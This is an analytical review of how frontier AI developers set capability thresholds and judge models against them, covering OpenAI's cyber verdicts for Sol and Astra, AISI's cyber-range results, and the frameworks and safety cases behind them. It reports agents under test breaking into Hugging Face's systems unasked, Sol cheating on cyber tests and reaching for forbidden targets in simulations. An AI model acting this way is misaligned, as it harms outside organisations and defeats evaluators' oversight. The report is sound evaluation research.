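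Without a threshold, a result also has no set consequences. Anthropic can add cyber safeguards whenever it wants, as it has for biology, but its scaling policy doesn't specify a level of cyber capability at which it must do so. This flexibility has some justification, because the same skills help defenders and damage from cyberattacks can build up gradually, with no obvious place to draw a line. But OpenAI faced the same difficulties, and its Critical threshold was still specific enough to test.

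### OpenAI's path from High to Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had treated a model as High in that category. By July, the evidence for a High rating was firmer. All three GPT-5.6 models exceeded OpenAI's indicative threshold on a set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, scored 96.7%. OpenAI had built this set from challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, because models had saturated most of the older ones.

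OpenAI still had to show that GPT-5.6 was below Critical. It gave Sol a large computing budget and several days to look for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. OpenAI treated a crash as a lead and required separate confirmation that the model could cause real damage. Sol found credible flaws and built parts of attacks, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI said this was because Sol lacked judgement about which leads to pursue and how to develop them. OpenAI counted the result as evidence that Sol was High but not Critical.

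This is one of the better below-threshold arguments the three developers have published. The task closely resembles what the threshold describes, and OpenAI explained what success would have looked like and identified the missing ability. OpenAI also reasoned that the smaller Terra and Luna must be below Critical because they were weaker than Sol on other tests. That inference is sound if OpenAI was right that Sol is below Critical.

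The test covered only one of the two ways to reach Critical, finding and exploiting zero-days. The other is planning and carrying out a novel attack from start to finish. OpenAI wrote in its June preview of GPT-5.6 that Sol and Terra had been unable to carry out such attacks on their own against hardened targets. The July card adds results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Sol completed one simulated attack on a corporate network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. It failed all ten attempts on a second, somewhat better defended network, but reached step 21 of 23 in three of them. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and getting within two steps of the end is not a wide margin.

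Evidence from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for offensive cyber skills, is harder to reconcile with the verdict. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol found and exploited serious zero-days in several real systems. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges involving current software and hardware, but none of the nine hardest. OpenAI could say that the systems Sol defeated weren't hardened enough to count, and Irregular noted that Sol remained limited against hardened targets. But nine failures only show that Sol's success rate on such challenges is probably below 28%. The threshold also concerns whether a model can exploit "many" systems, which a low success rate doesn't rule out, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will exploit many systems if an attacker can try hundreds.

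OpenAI's next verdict, issued as a precaution on August 7, was that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI was following the approach it took in 2025, when its models began to show advanced biology skills. OpenAI didn't explain which result created the doubt or what would remove it.

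The September 1 announcement was much more specific. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better*. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days in the process. The announcement also cited the complete attacks Astra had built on a hardened browser and operating system.

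These complete attacks had been missing in July, which supported the verdict of "below Critical", and their appearance supported changing it to "Critical". The test's outcome could therefore change the verdict, an obvious requirement that several of the verdicts on biology and AI research fail. The evidence still doesn't fully match the threshold's wording, because a browser and an operating system aren't "many" systems, and OpenAI didn't explain how it generalised from two. A very literal reader could have argued that Astra was still below the threshold, but OpenAI sensibly took the stricter view.

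In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical. In the headings of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that the cyber tests "inform the assessment" of Critical capability, while the biology tests are "used to assess" it. This may only be a difference in drafting, but it fits a process in which experts decide, using the scores as one input.

Google currently says it can't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the first cyber level. This is harder to interpret because the level's wording, "sufficient uplift", doesn't describe a result that a tester could look for, whereas OpenAI's wording does.

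### A network that AISI expected to hold

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the best outside check on OpenAI's ratings. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberate way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

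The rule for a run of failures also works for a run of successes. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a success rate of at least about 78% on this network, so luck isn't a plausible explanation.

Zero Energy resembles the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that concerns novel attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI gave the models only a goal, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. The Romanian news site Curs de Guvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

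The results do not establish the rating on their own. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started from what AISI called "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The attack was therefore not quite end to end. No security team monitored the network or responded, some of the usual Windows protections were off, and the network was smaller and tidier than most real ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

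Other features of the test could also have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI says that better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results, so it treats them as a lower bound on what the models can do. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also specifies that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capability, not what the public could do with the released versions.

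Sol's failures support OpenAI's summer conclusion that it was below Critical, especially because it failed a test that its successors always passed. The test also shows how quickly such a conclusion can become outdated. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed the simulated corporate network that Sol later completed in seven of ten attempts. AISI raised its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still outpaced them. A developer that relies on a model's distance from the threshold has to allow for its own forecasts being just as wrong.

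### What the Hugging Face intrusion shows

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had announced weeks earlier that Sol was below Critical.

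The intrusion doesn't show that this verdict was wrong. Critical requires an attack on hardened targets, so whether it was wrong depends on how well defended the affected systems were and how much of the work Sol could have done without the stronger model. But the intrusion does show that agents including a below-Critical model could do real harm to an outside company that nobody had asked them to attack. "Below Critical" therefore doesn't mean "unable to break into a real company."

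OpenAI's scoring would also have hidden this ability. On ExploitGym, a model succeeds only if it uses the intended flaw. That is a sensible way to measure one skill, but an agent that broke into another company to pass the test would get the same score as one that did nothing. In a milder example from the GPT-5.6 card, AISI found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples on its cyber tests. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an external service and set off a security alert. A developer that records such episodes only as misbehaviour could miss what they show about the model's capabilities.

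The verdict also mattered because the intrusion happened during testing inside OpenAI, where the framework required less protection for a model below Critical. OpenAI says its production safeguards at the time would probably have prevented the incident, but the agents were not running under them.

OpenAI has since tested models in a simulation based on the incident. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. If that result holds outside the test, Astra is less likely to attack on its own initiative, despite its higher capability rating. Capability thresholds can't capture this difference because they concern what a model can do when someone wants it to.

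### Cyber thresholds as probabilities

Jackson and colleagues think developers should estimate how likely harm is instead of treating cyber thresholds as yes-or-no questions. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities connected by arrows. Each quantity, such as the quality of the messages a model can write or the strength of a company's defences, has several possible states, each with a probability. The arrows show how the state of one quantity changes the probabilities of another. New evidence about one quantity is used to update the rest.

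A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work for phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up access. Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model writes messages as convincing as an expert's. If it does, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into a given company; if it doesn't, the chance is 4%. The overall chance of a break-in is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4% = 5.8%. Testers then find that employees often fall for the model's messages, and the developer raises its estimate from 30% to 80%. The overall chance rises to 8.8%, which would put the model over the limit if the developer had set it at 8%.

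In this version, the linking assumptions are the numbers 10% and 4%. A critic who thinks staff training has made phishing much harder can dispute those numbers directly, which nobody can do with a phrase like "sufficient uplift". The method also uses partial evidence. Sol's 19 successes in 197 challenges would raise the estimated danger by some amount, whereas under a yes-or-no threshold OpenAI had to decide whether they counted at all.

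The proposal has two serious difficulties. The first is a lack of data. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-assisted attacks may be sparse, so developers would have to fill many of the gaps with expert estimates, and a network built on poor estimates would give precise but wrong answers. Phishing is a favourable example because companies see so much of it. There is far less data on how often a model that can find zero-days would cause a disaster. The second difficulty is that the network can estimate a risk but doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a limit, and they note that no widely agreed criteria exist for setting one.

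A network could still reflect changes that a capability threshold misses. The same model becomes less dangerous if companies fix flaws faster, and more dangerous if criminals obtain a copy without safeguards. Under OpenAI's wording, its rating would not change in either case.

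## Do developers say in advance what result would cross a threshold?

OpenAI changed its cyber verdict from "below Critical" to "Critical" in about two months. The threshold described working attacks on well-defended software, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to build and Astra built. Outsiders can follow few other verdicts this easily. Developers usually name scores that prompt a closer look, leave the decision to judgement, and explain afterwards why a high score didn't change the verdict.

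### Three developers and three dangers

The table covers the latest frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and recent verdicts under them. A deciding result is one that would change the verdict by itself.

| Developer and domain | Threshold? | Deciding result named? | Named before testing? | Reason given for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | Yes | Yes, a doubled pace of AI progress, but no set way to measure it | Yes, with a baseline added in July 2026 | For the baseline, but not for the factor of two |
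| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | Yes, two | No; mostly qualitative evidence decided the Mythos 5.1 verdict | No | No |
| Anthropic, cyber | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, AI research | Yes, two | Critical: a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months. High: only preset scores that prompt review | Yes | For using debugging as a test, but not for the cut-off |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Yes, two | Only preset scores that prompt review | Yes, the preset scores | Partly; some cut-offs match experts' scores |
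| OpenAI, cyber | Yes, two | Critical: attacks on "many" hardened systems, with no number. High: only preset scores | Yes | Partly; the main test closely resembles the threshold |
| Google, AI research | Yes, two | Only alert thresholds that prompt review | Yes, but the framework defines them without figures | Only that they should give early warning |
| Google, biology and chemistry | Yes | Same as above | Same as above | Same as above |
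| Google, cyber | Yes | Same as above | Same as above | Same as above |

Readers can tell roughly what would show that a threshold has been crossed in only three cases: Anthropic's doubled pace of progress and OpenAI's Critical levels for AI research and cyber. These Critical levels are so close to the danger itself that they give little warning. OpenAI's High levels are meant to give that warning, and they depend on preset scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the tests. Outsiders therefore learn the scores from one system card at a time.

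Developers can clear a model when it stays below their preset scores, but when it exceeds one, they only start a discussion. That is reasonable for any single test, but it becomes a problem when a model exceeds most of the scores and the developer still concludes that it is below the threshold, as Anthropic did after its AI research tests in November 2025.

Google can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, if Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may update the threshold so that the safety buffer "remains appropriate". Unless Google publishes the old and new figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the new threshold is better placed or no longer gives a useful warning. Frontier Risk considered version 3.1 an improvement overall, but noted that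 it still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

### Rules that arrive days before the verdict

OpenAI dated the second version of its Preparedness Framework April 15, 2025. The next day it published the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under that version, and reported that neither model reached High in any of the three categories. Its staff presumably worked from drafts, since one day would hardly have been enough to run the tests, but the public saw the thresholds only a day before the first results.

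Anthropic has also changed its rules shortly before applying them. It introduced the current wording on novel weapons two weeks before the Mythos 5 card, and the current wording on AI research a week before the cutoff date for METR's assessment of its risks. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard it was about to apply for the first time. According to its change log, the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards than by stealing it.

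Each of these changes may have been an improvement, and Anthropic published reasons for its own. But staff who rewrite a rule in the last weeks of testing probably know roughly how the model is doing, so even a well-argued change can look like an adjustment to fit the result. A developer could avoid this suspicion by applying new wording only to models it hasn't begun to test, or by reporting the verdict under both wordings.

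### What is missing from the model reports

Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the three developers' reports in June 2025 and concluded that they mostly didn't support the companies' claims. He examined each company's biology verdict and cyber verdict. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, he found no statement of what result would have changed either verdict. Anthropic gave more cut-offs but left most of them unexplained.

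He runs a separate site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, that examines the companies' evaluations in more detail. In AI Lab Watch, he argues that companies should find it easy to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, whereas better elicitation and real accountability would take more work. An explanation requires no new experiments, and a company that reached its verdict in good faith should already have one.

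His review is one critic's close reading. In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They assessed the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist of what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and other researchers drew up STREAM in consultation with experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

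For most tests, two of the three researchers independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, and invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the ratings. For 16 of the 23 criteria, they found at least one report that satisfied the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one that satisfied it fully. Individual reports did much worse. Even counting partial credit, the Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 applicable criteria for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

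All three reports fell short on seven criteria. One of these is whether the developer stated "falsification" conditions, meaning the evidence that would have led it to a different conclusion, and registered them beforehand. Reed and colleagues consider it especially important to state what would have led to a higher risk rating. They credit OpenAI with setting indicative scores internally and Anthropic with publishing cut-offs for individual tests. But neither company said how the test results would combine into a verdict, so even a reader who knew every cut-off would not know how many a model had to pass.

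Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, and the new model looked somewhat better than its predecessors. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other published work and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Still, readers of Google's report could not have known that a below-threshold verdict had to account for results at or above expert level.

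The study covers three reports from a few months in 2025 and only one kind of test. It leaves out trials with human participants and open-ended sessions with experts, on which some verdicts relied heavily. Reed and colleagues chose companies that already published more than most, and their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. Their finding therefore shows that even these companies left out falsification conditions in spring 2025, but it is weaker evidence about the much longer reports of 2026.

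### What is missing from the frameworks

A system card might not state what result would cross a threshold because the developer's framework already does. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most of the 12 policies that AI companies have published set capability thresholds, and developers compare test results with them to determine whether a model has crossed one. The decision is less mechanical than this description suggests.

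In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a group that studies how AI companies manage risk. One or two people gave the first scores, two others checked them for consistency, and the team published its reasoning for each company's score on each criterion. The median company scored 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Google DeepMind scored 20%.

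Companies scored especially low on giving thresholds in numbers, with eight of the 12 at 10% or less. Most used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Stelling and colleagues cite OpenAI's Critical level for AI research as an exception, because it specifies making progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

They also looked for a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk a company will accept, stated as both the severity of the harm and its likelihood. No company had one. OpenAI puts figures on severe harm but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Suppose two developers agree that a model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. A developer that tolerates a 1-in-100 chance would put the model below its threshold, and one that tolerates a 1-in-10,000 chance would put it above, though neither would have misread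 the evidence.

Without a risk tolerance, a developer can't show that it put the threshold in the right place. Stelling and colleagues looked for an argument, made in advance, that each threshold and the safeguards it triggers would together keep the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it explained how its security levels relate to particular threats. Half the companies scored 10% or less.

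Some thresholds had also become less precise. The February 2025 version of Google's framework described one AI research level as a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", compared with progress in 2020–2024. In September, Google replaced this with a comparison with "historical rates". It also merged two cyber thresholds, which had numerical benchmarks, into one without them. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. Google may have narrowed its attention to the right dangers, but it made the AI research level harder to check, because testers no longer have a number or a dated baseline to compare their measurements with.

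xAI's case is more worrying. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4's cyber results exceeded them in July 2025, and that the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. An advance commitment should prevent a company from removing a threshold just after a model has passed it. xAI may have had a good reason, such as the draft thresholds being too low, but without a published explanation outsiders can reasonably assume that it removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

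These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A company can also score well even if its threshold is badly placed. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the company's score doesn't reflect its 2026 rewrite. Their benchmark is deliberately demanding, so the absolute scores are less informative than the comparisons between criteria.

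### The case for naming the result first

Zvi Mowshowitz has turned the critics' complaint into a rule. He says people should presume that a model has a property if it passes every test for that property, and that anyone who disagrees needs better tests.

A test result supports a verdict only if a different result would have counted against it. If a developer would have put its model below the threshold whatever the scores, the verdict reflects only what the developer believed before testing. Readers can't tell whether this happened unless the developer says what results would have changed its mind. Saying so after testing is weaker evidence, because anyone can claim that they would have responded to a result that didn't occur.

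A developer that decides how to read its results after seeing them can be much more likely to clear a dangerous model than one that decides in advance, even if its staff find each choice sensible. Suppose a model is over the threshold and there are five defensible ways to read its results, such as using the median or the mean, or counting or excluding a test that seems flawed. Suppose also that each reading has an independent 30% chance of making the model look safe. A developer that chooses one reading in advance clears the model 30% of the time. One that tries all five and picks whichever supports release clears it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). These numbers are invented, and real readings of the same data would not be fully independent, which would lower the second figure.

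A model might pass every existing test only because the tests are all short and easy to mark. Anthropic said this about Opus 4.5 and AI research, and it was probably right. This possibility can make Mowshowitz's rule seem too strict, but it is a reason to develop longer tests, which the rule already allows for. The disagreement is about how to treat the model until those tests exist.

In May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help beginners make weapons, it assumed the model could and applied the stricter safeguards. But in November, when Opus 4.5 passed most of the AI research tests, Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold and turned to a staff survey.

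What a developer must do after presuming that a model has crossed a threshold may explain part of the difference. Anthropic later wrote that it had been able to introduce the May safeguards at reasonable cost and without waiting for other companies. It thought that one company might be unable to achieve the measures for higher levels alone, and cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". A developer that can't meet the requirements has to stop work if it presumes that its model has crossed the threshold, and it will want strong evidence before stopping if it expects less careful rivals to take the lead.

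This argument has weakened since Anthropic rewrote its policy, because crossing the AI research threshold now rarely requires the company to pause. Anthropic could treat a borderline model as over the threshold, publish its doubts, and continue.

### Why Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests the company specified beforehand. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It said predefined tests "may miss emerging risks" and might be too conservative. It also said its most accurate tests changed so often that having the Board approve them in advance was impractical.

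One threshold in Anthropic's policy turned out to be too cautious. The 2023 version called for stricter safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic chose this trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the real dangers were. By 2024 it had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, didn't need the stricter safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing. If Anthropic had been unable to revise the rule, it would have had to direct its security effort at the wrong danger.

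The company had committed to a full round of tests every three months, but found that testing so often left teams less time for more thorough evaluations and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below, saying that thresholds don't naturally come in matching levels.

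By February 2026 Anthropic had a more basic objection to preset capability levels, which it had found "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it couldn't say whether they had passed them. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't remove the doubt, because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic therefore declines to specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google similarly writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

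The SaferAI scores give this argument some support. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 companies had written down for each criterion. It would score 75% for governance, such as oversight committees and audits. The median company scored 20%, so most companies are not using methods that already exist. For risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, it would score only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed to score higher may not exist yet. But the median for risk analysis was 17%, so the typical company could have more than doubled its score by copying its peers.

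Developers can also say that some details are dangerous to publish. This is a good reason to withhold test questions about pathogens but not the cut-off score, because an attacker who learns that 80% on a secret exam would trigger stricter safeguards learns nothing about making a weapon. Even the questions need not be entirely secret. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one example with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI has done before, and letting an independent group confirm whatever must stay private. One question also reveals too little for future models to learn the test from it. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle in AI research, where the measurements can help competitors.

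Flexibility has a drawback that the developers mention less often. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) calls flexibility the fundamental design principle of the 2026 policy, and argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. An employee, investor or official who planned around a fixed rule is worse off when it becomes a matter of judgement, even if the judgement is good.

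Anthropic's 2024 objections are strong against a policy in which a fixed list of tests settles the verdict with no exceptions. They are much weaker against the proposal from Reed and colleagues, who ask developers to publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk than expected. Under that proposal, a developer that learned something new could still warn of an emerging risk that the tests missed, or overrule tests that proved too strict and explain why. The ambiguity that Anthropic described in 2026 would remain, because a developer may not know which result would be decisive. But it could say so publicly before testing, and readers would then know not to treat a low score as reassurance.

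### What a fixed rule can get wrong

Even a non-binding rule can mislead if the developer specifies too little. A cut-off, for example, is only informative if the developer also specifies the test conditions, because otherwise it can stay below the cut-off by putting less effort into eliciting the model's abilities. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, whereas METR had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, while Anthropic said only that the two sets of scores weren't directly comparable. The model would have scored below a cut-off of 0.4 in Anthropic's tests and above it in METR's.

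The method of counting matters too, as Google's recalculated score for Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. By mid-2025, according to Stein-Perlman, it was giving models one attempt at AI research tasks. Such a change could alter the verdict even if the cut-off for the whole test stayed the same.

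A rule can also commit a developer to the wrong test. Reed and colleagues give an example from virology. OpenAI used a version of a test with one correct answer per question, and its o1 and o3 models both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. If OpenAI had promised to reassess its biology verdict only when scores rose on the single-answer version, it would have missed a real improvement. This example supports Anthropic's worry that predefined tests may miss emerging risks. A developer can reduce the danger by saying in advance when it will consider a test too easy to use.

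Many tests with strict cut-offs would also produce false alarms. If a developer runs ten independent tests and each wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, at least one will flag it 40% of the time. Staff would soon learn to explain alarms away, and might do so with a real one. A rule that combines the results, such as "three of these ten, or either of these two", would cause fewer false alarms. It would also answer Reed and colleagues' complaint that published cut-offs don't show how the evidence is combined.

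Finally, a sharp cut-off exaggerates small differences, such as the gap between 1.97 and 2 in Anthropic's uplift trial and in one measure of its research speed-up. Developers should account for uncertainty by promising to treat a model as below the threshold only if the top of the interval around their estimate is below the cut-off. This gives them a reason to run larger trials, which narrow the interval. Under a plain cut-off, a dangerous model is more likely to score below the threshold if the trial is small and noisy.

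### Whether a reason given afterwards is good enough

A reason can be correct even if the developer didn't give it in advance. Anthropic was right that its short research tasks didn't cover a junior researcher's job, and ignoring this just because Anthropic hadn't written it down earlier would have been foolish. One test of such a reason is whether the developer would have accepted it as an argument for the opposite conclusion. When Opus 4.5 beat experts at bioinformatics, Anthropic decided that the lead was too small to matter. If the model had scored slightly below the experts, Anthropic probably wouldn't have dismissed the gap for the same reason.

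A reason given after testing becomes much more useful if the developer applies it to the next model. OpenAI explained why Sol fell short of its Critical cyber threshold only after testing Sol, but it then applied that explanation to Astra as a rule set in advance.

Anthropic set a decision rule for its staff survey about Opus 4.5 but not for the one about Opus 4.6. Critics had found the first rule too lenient, so Anthropic had good grounds to replace it. But by dropping it without a replacement, the company lost the chance to show that a survey result could change its verdict.

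Anthropic could use its latest biology verdict the way OpenAI used Sol. That verdict relied on what experts failed to get from Mythos 5.1. Before testing the next model, Anthropic could write down what those experts would have to see to conclude that a team no longer needed a world-leading specialist, how many of them would have to agree, and how long they would have with the model.

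## What has been proposed to connect thresholds to evidence, and what does the law require?

A developer that says before testing which result will decide whether a model is below a threshold still has to explain why that result would decide it. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms give this kind of explanation in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, which sets out its assumptions and evidence. AI researchers have borrowed the format, and one group has tried to replace phrases like "significantly help" with criteria that a study can test. Outside reviewers working inside the companies now read some of the developers' arguments. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also imposed duties on developers, but only the European rules clearly cover the argument as well as the conclusion.

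### An argument from inability, written out

The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it can't do the dangerous thing. In 2024, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer starts by claiming that its model can't cause unacceptable harm. It then lists the ways the harm could happen, derives proxy tests from each, sets the test conditions, and reports the results. Each step needs its own support, so the developer must defend the three assumptions that *Declare and Justify* lists for existing models. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers already use all these pieces but leave the argument connecting them implicit.

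OpenAI's July 2026 conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was below its Critical cyber threshold is a good example to rewrite this way, because OpenAI published more of its argument than developers usually do.

| Part of the argument | Content | Supplied by OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Sol does not have Critical cyber capability | Yes |
| Definition | A model reaches Critical by exploiting zero-days in many hardened systems unaided, or by carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Yes, in its framework |
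| Sub-claim on zero-days | Sol can't exploit them in many hardened systems | Yes |
| Evidence | In several days, with a large computing budget, Sol found flaws and built parts of attacks but no complete exploit | Yes |
| Assumption | The software in the test was no harder to attack than the systems the threshold describes | Left implicit |
| Assumption | Nobody else could get more out of Sol, now or with later tools | No; OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound |
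| Sub-claim on novel attacks | Sol can't carry one out from start to finish | Yes |
| Evidence | Sol failed all ten attempts on AISI's better-defended network, three of them within two steps of the end | Yes |
| Assumption | Ten failures on one network show inability | Left implicit |

OpenAI supplied every claim and every result but didn't explain how the results support the claims. In one case they conflict, because the verdict needs an upper bound on the model's capability and OpenAI's framework treats its test results as a lower bound. Readers can miss this conflict when the two statements appear in different documents, but a safety case puts them a few lines apart.

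OpenAI could repair the argument by making a narrower claim, such as "an attacker with a million dollars of computing and three months of tool-building would not get a complete browser exploit out of Sol." Testers could try to refute that, whereas "Sol can't do this" is nearly impossible to support. OpenAI would also know to test again when tools improve or computing gets cheaper.

A safety case also has to address evidence against its conclusion. Irregular found that Sol exploited serious zero-days in several real systems, so the rewritten argument needs to include a reason why those systems weren't hardened enough to count toward the threshold.

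Barnett and Thiergart describe a problem for arguments built from sub-claims. A model may narrowly fail every component of a dangerous task, and so look safe on each one, yet learn the missing skill from the material it works through during a real task. This concern applies to Sol, which had already built parts of attacks.

Later work mostly moves away from arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case that relies on monitoring and restricting the model. Clymer and colleagues sketched one that relies on safeguards against misuse, with the developer estimating how much effort it takes to get around them. This shift follows the growth in models' capabilities. Once OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, for example, it could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous capabilities in that area.

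### Criteria fixed before a study of weapons planning

A safety case needs measurable sub-claims. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, published what they call threshold exceedance criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The criteria specify most of what developers' wording leaves open.

For the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the person helped must have passed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but not have completed a degree in it. The nuclear scenario has no minimum coursework. The weapon must be meant to cause at least 100 casualties, and the person's plan must cover most of the steps to using it, such as getting materials, producing the weapon and delivering it. The baseline is public tools such as a search engine.

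To count as "material uplift", the model's help must improve some measure of the plans by a statistically significant amount, after a correction for testing many measures at once, and by at least 10% of the measure's range, for example 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100%. Both conditions must hold for plans that people write from scratch with the model and for plans that they revise with it. A model exceeds the threshold only if it also meets three further criteria. Experts must rate its instruction as equal to a PhD-level teacher's in at least 10% of cases, it must give technical instructions in more than 70% of cases, and the experts' estimates of success must exceed a level based on how often real attempts have succeeded.

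To try out the criteria, the researchers invited over 7,000 people, checked the backgrounds of those who registered, and divided the final 527 participants into three groups. The first group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The second group never had the model, and the third had it from the start. Each participant played a fictional attacker with a fixed budget, $7,500 in most scenarios. Four to six experts from a panel of 67 graded each plan without knowing whether the model had helped with it.

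The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological, 26% of nuclear and 19% of biological ones, all above the 10% bar. But only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and only they met every criterion. Amazon's team then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filter. When they retested the model, it no longer exceeded the criteria.

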